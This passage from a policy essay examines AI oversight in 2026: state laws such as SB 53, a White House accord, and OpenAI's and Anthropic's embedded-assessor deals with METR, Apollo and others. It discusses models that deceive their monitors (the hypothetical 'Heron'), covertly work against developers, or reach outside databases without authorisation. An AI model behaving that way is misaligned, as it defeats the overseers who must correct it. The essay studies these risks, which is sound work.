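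Publishing the description still has an effect, because a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can bring the case. A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make them vague. For example, it would be hard to show that Google DeepMind had broken its rule that "the appropriate governance function" must accept a risk, since nobody outside the company knows who that is. The penalty is also very small for companies of this size.

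SB 53's whistleblower rules help reviewers more directly. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which describes Heron's reviewers well. A large developer must give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update them monthly on the investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. An executive accused in a report does not receive it. A reviewer who faces retaliation can sue.

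An objection can therefore reach the board without passing through the executive who rejected it. But the protection applies only if the reviewer reasonably believes that the company has broken this law or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. A tester who thinks nine days is too short, or that a model "feels" slightly off, might not be protected. A quarterly report could also arrive two months after the launch.

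SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Legislators removed a provision from an earlier draft that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law before it passed.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois has passed SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the legislation in all three states as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such rules can reveal who makes release decisions while leaving those decisions with the same people.

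### The first year of "trust but verify"

California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify.'" *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies have the power to check what the companies claim.

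A year after the law passed, the second half of that arrangement is less developed than the first. Singer and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step, but they think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. They also point out that dangers that were hypothetical before the law passed have since been documented, including models gaining unauthorised access to outside databases.

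They leave California to decide how detailed a company's framework should be, and that choice directly affects internal review. If the state required more detail, Google DeepMind might have to disclose who sits on its Launch Review forum and whether executives can overrule it. Disclosure would not stop executives from overruling the forum, but a director, a journalist or a regulator would know what to ask.

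The list of contributors to the Carnegie study shows how few people know this subject well. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third now works for the California office that receives the companies' reports. A fourth works at Transluce, which is now assessing OpenAI from the inside. These jobs don't discredit the study, but the shortage of experts will make strict conflict-of-interest rules hard to follow.

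### Who may audit, and who has to be audited

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, described in Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will allow only registered auditors to check whether a company's controls comply with state law. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of "independent verification organizations", which hold credentials from the state.

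Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial or other interest would likely impair their objectivity. They also may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who in the previous 12 months was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. These protections are similar to those for internal auditors, and none of the frameworks discussed here gives a company's own safety reviewers as much protection.

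However, neither law requires developers to have an audit. A company might still want one because an audit can reduce its legal liability, but that also gives it a reason to prefer a lenient auditor. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member behind both laws, said that contracts between evaluators and the companies whose products they evaluate can create a conflict of interest.

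On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that moved some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also convened experts to recommend, in November, whether California should require companies building the most powerful systems to have embedded evaluators, and whether it should define an adequate audit. An embedding requirement would apply even to companies that don't want audits, whereas registration and conflict-of-interest rules improve the audits that companies choose to have.

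### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee oversees both sets of findings and makes sure the company deals with them.

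The accord asks for more than SB 53 does, because it calls for a separate internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee that hears from both. Most of this resembles what Schuett proposes. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and is not supervised by any federal agency. It also does not identify the auditors or set technical standards for their work, so a company could hire a friendly evaluator for a narrow test and claim to have complied.

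OpenAI's directors are also under a more binding obligation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions when they allowed the company to restructure. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits humanity when they make decisions on safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the agreements, considers this the most important concession. A director who hears that the Safety Advisory Group opposed a launch should therefore give no weight to the revenue at stake. But the obligation applies to directors, and the chief executive decides before they do.

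### The first assessors inside OpenAI

Outside assessors tested AI models long before anyone proposed embedding them in AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. OpenAI kept a good deal of control over what the testers could publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

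A closer arrangement began on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot that ended on 11 August. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on company devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

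The researchers found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including its monitoring of its own agents. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring as it stood up to and including 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked.

The work was useful, and a reviewer without inside access could hardly have done it. The public learned much less from it than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Keeping a detailed list of security holes private is reasonable, but readers of the summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed only such details. METR and Redwood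 said they expected more transparency in later evaluations.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face attack, and their account shows how much an invited assessor can depend on the company. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data they received, and got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented, though they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

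The two groups stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually had. They also admitted that they worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An evaluator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

### Altman's pledge

On 12 September Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. He wanted the evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI said a few days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

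Two people familiar with the negotiations that followed the pledges told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators could take trade secrets to a rival. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators as they worked. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

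Both companies have a real interest in keeping training details secret, since a competitor would pay for what an evaluator learns about how a frontier model was trained. But to judge a risk, readers may need the information a company most wants to hide. For example, an assessor might conclude that Heron learned to deceive its monitors because of how its developer rewarded it, and the reward method might be what the developer wants to keep secret.

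### The November agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the same day California sued it. Apollo Research and METR study how models misbehave, Transluce works on AI evaluation, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability. These "embedded assessors", as OpenAI calls them, can see some of the same internal material as its researchers, depending on the task.

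Apollo has the most detailed terms, which thezvi quotes. A team of six will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward models for covertly working against their developers, that demanding tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. If any of these claims is false, internal reviewers may have cleared models based on evidence that the models had distorted.

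METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. The two have yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring.

Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough. Goodfire will analyse the internals of models to help monitor and debug training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

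| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers without detection | Selected models and snapshots, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Snapshots, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
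| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents and researchers | Its findings, except on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers analyse model internals | What it learns as the work progresses |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Internal systems, roughly as for the company's own risk teams | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions that it can publicly question |

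### Less than an employee would see

Critics objected that OpenAI's agreements fall well short of the September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). She said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and argued that these conversations help assessors find their blind spots. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

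Apollo's assessors can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. A reviewer whose objection was ignored would therefore find it hard to tell them in confidence.

The rule on publishing such conversations is even stricter. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible in part, because a casual remark may be wrong or lack context. But if a tester told Apollo that an executive had overruled her on Heron, and no document available to Apollo recorded it, the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

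Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knows how such work is done, but he also has a grievance against the company. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that he asked colleagues why they had to after Altman's pledge.

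Thezvi's most serious criticism is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking this was central to the proposal Amodei made and Altman accepted. The assessments do examine technical claims that the internal review relies on, and thezvi considers all four worthwhile. He also notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to arrange them.

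OpenAI says that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. Both statements are consistent with the published terms, but they do not show that assessors have access like an employee's. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which never promised such access.

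### Anthropic's version

Anthropic has come closer to meeting its own pledge. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

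Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This is nearly the opposite of Apollo's approved list. It also removes a weakness of METR's earlier reviews, which relied on documents and answers that Anthropic supplied.

Few other assessors have these terms. Anthropic is building three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the highest. In the lowest, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Given the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters, an evaluator free to publish would be most valuable on this chapter. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio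 more access and freedom after the review.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors regulators station permanently in large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its inspector. Anthropic chose METR, and CNA reports that experts see this as a threat to independence at both companies. METR also has reason to be careful because it now works inside two rivals and could lose a great deal if either stopped trusting it.

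### Four levels of assurance

Companies could describe both a six-week study of test quality and a full audit as independent assessment, so readers need a way to tell them apart. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and now works at AVERI, which promotes such audits.

At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions. At the fourth and highest level, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

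Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the best of existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They say the companies closest to the state of the art should soon reach the second, in which assessors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. They do not think the third and fourth levels are technically or organisationally possible yet.

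METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to be moving toward the second level, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models. OpenAI's four agreements fit less easily on the scale, because they give deep access to particular subjects but no view of the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues warn against judging a whole company by one part of it. For example, Apollo could find that every claim it tested was true while executives were ignoring the Safety Advisory Group on another danger.

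Their proposal also covers the auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships with the company and work under standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait out a cooling-off period. A non-profit body with government backing would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change. This matters because a developer may retrain a model soon after an audit.

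Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay for its audit, which is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit if audits became common. The proposal is also untested, and nobody has yet shown that an audit at the second level would catch more than a good internal review.

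### Seeing an override, stopping a release

To detect an override, an assessor needs to see what the reviewers recommended and what the decision-maker then did. At OpenAI, this would mean comparing the Safety Advisory Group's written recommendations with leadership's decisions, but none of the four published scopes includes them. A second assessment by Transluce might come close. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry it out over about eight weeks in early 2027, with information on how test results inform decisions to release a model.

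METR has a better chance of detecting an override at Anthropic, where it can examine the company's practices. It could compare the internal comments on a risk report with the final text. A disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer might not show up in those documents, and Anthropic has not disclosed whether METR can see their discussions. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors governance records and interviews with staff, the two sources most likely to reveal an override.

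None of the published terms lets an assessor stop a release. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she has in mind include a duty to fix the deficiencies that testers find and a channel for telling outsiders about failed safety checks. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require embedded evaluators. With a legal right to be present, evaluators would not need an invitation, but they would still need someone with the power to act on their findings.

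In California that would be the attorney general, who can ask a court for penalties and for changes to a company's practices. The European Commission has more direct powers under the AI Act. It can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers could take Heron off the European market, but they would not affect the model's use inside an American company. The Commission would also have to learn of the danger first, and much of what it knows about a new model comes from the developer's own report.
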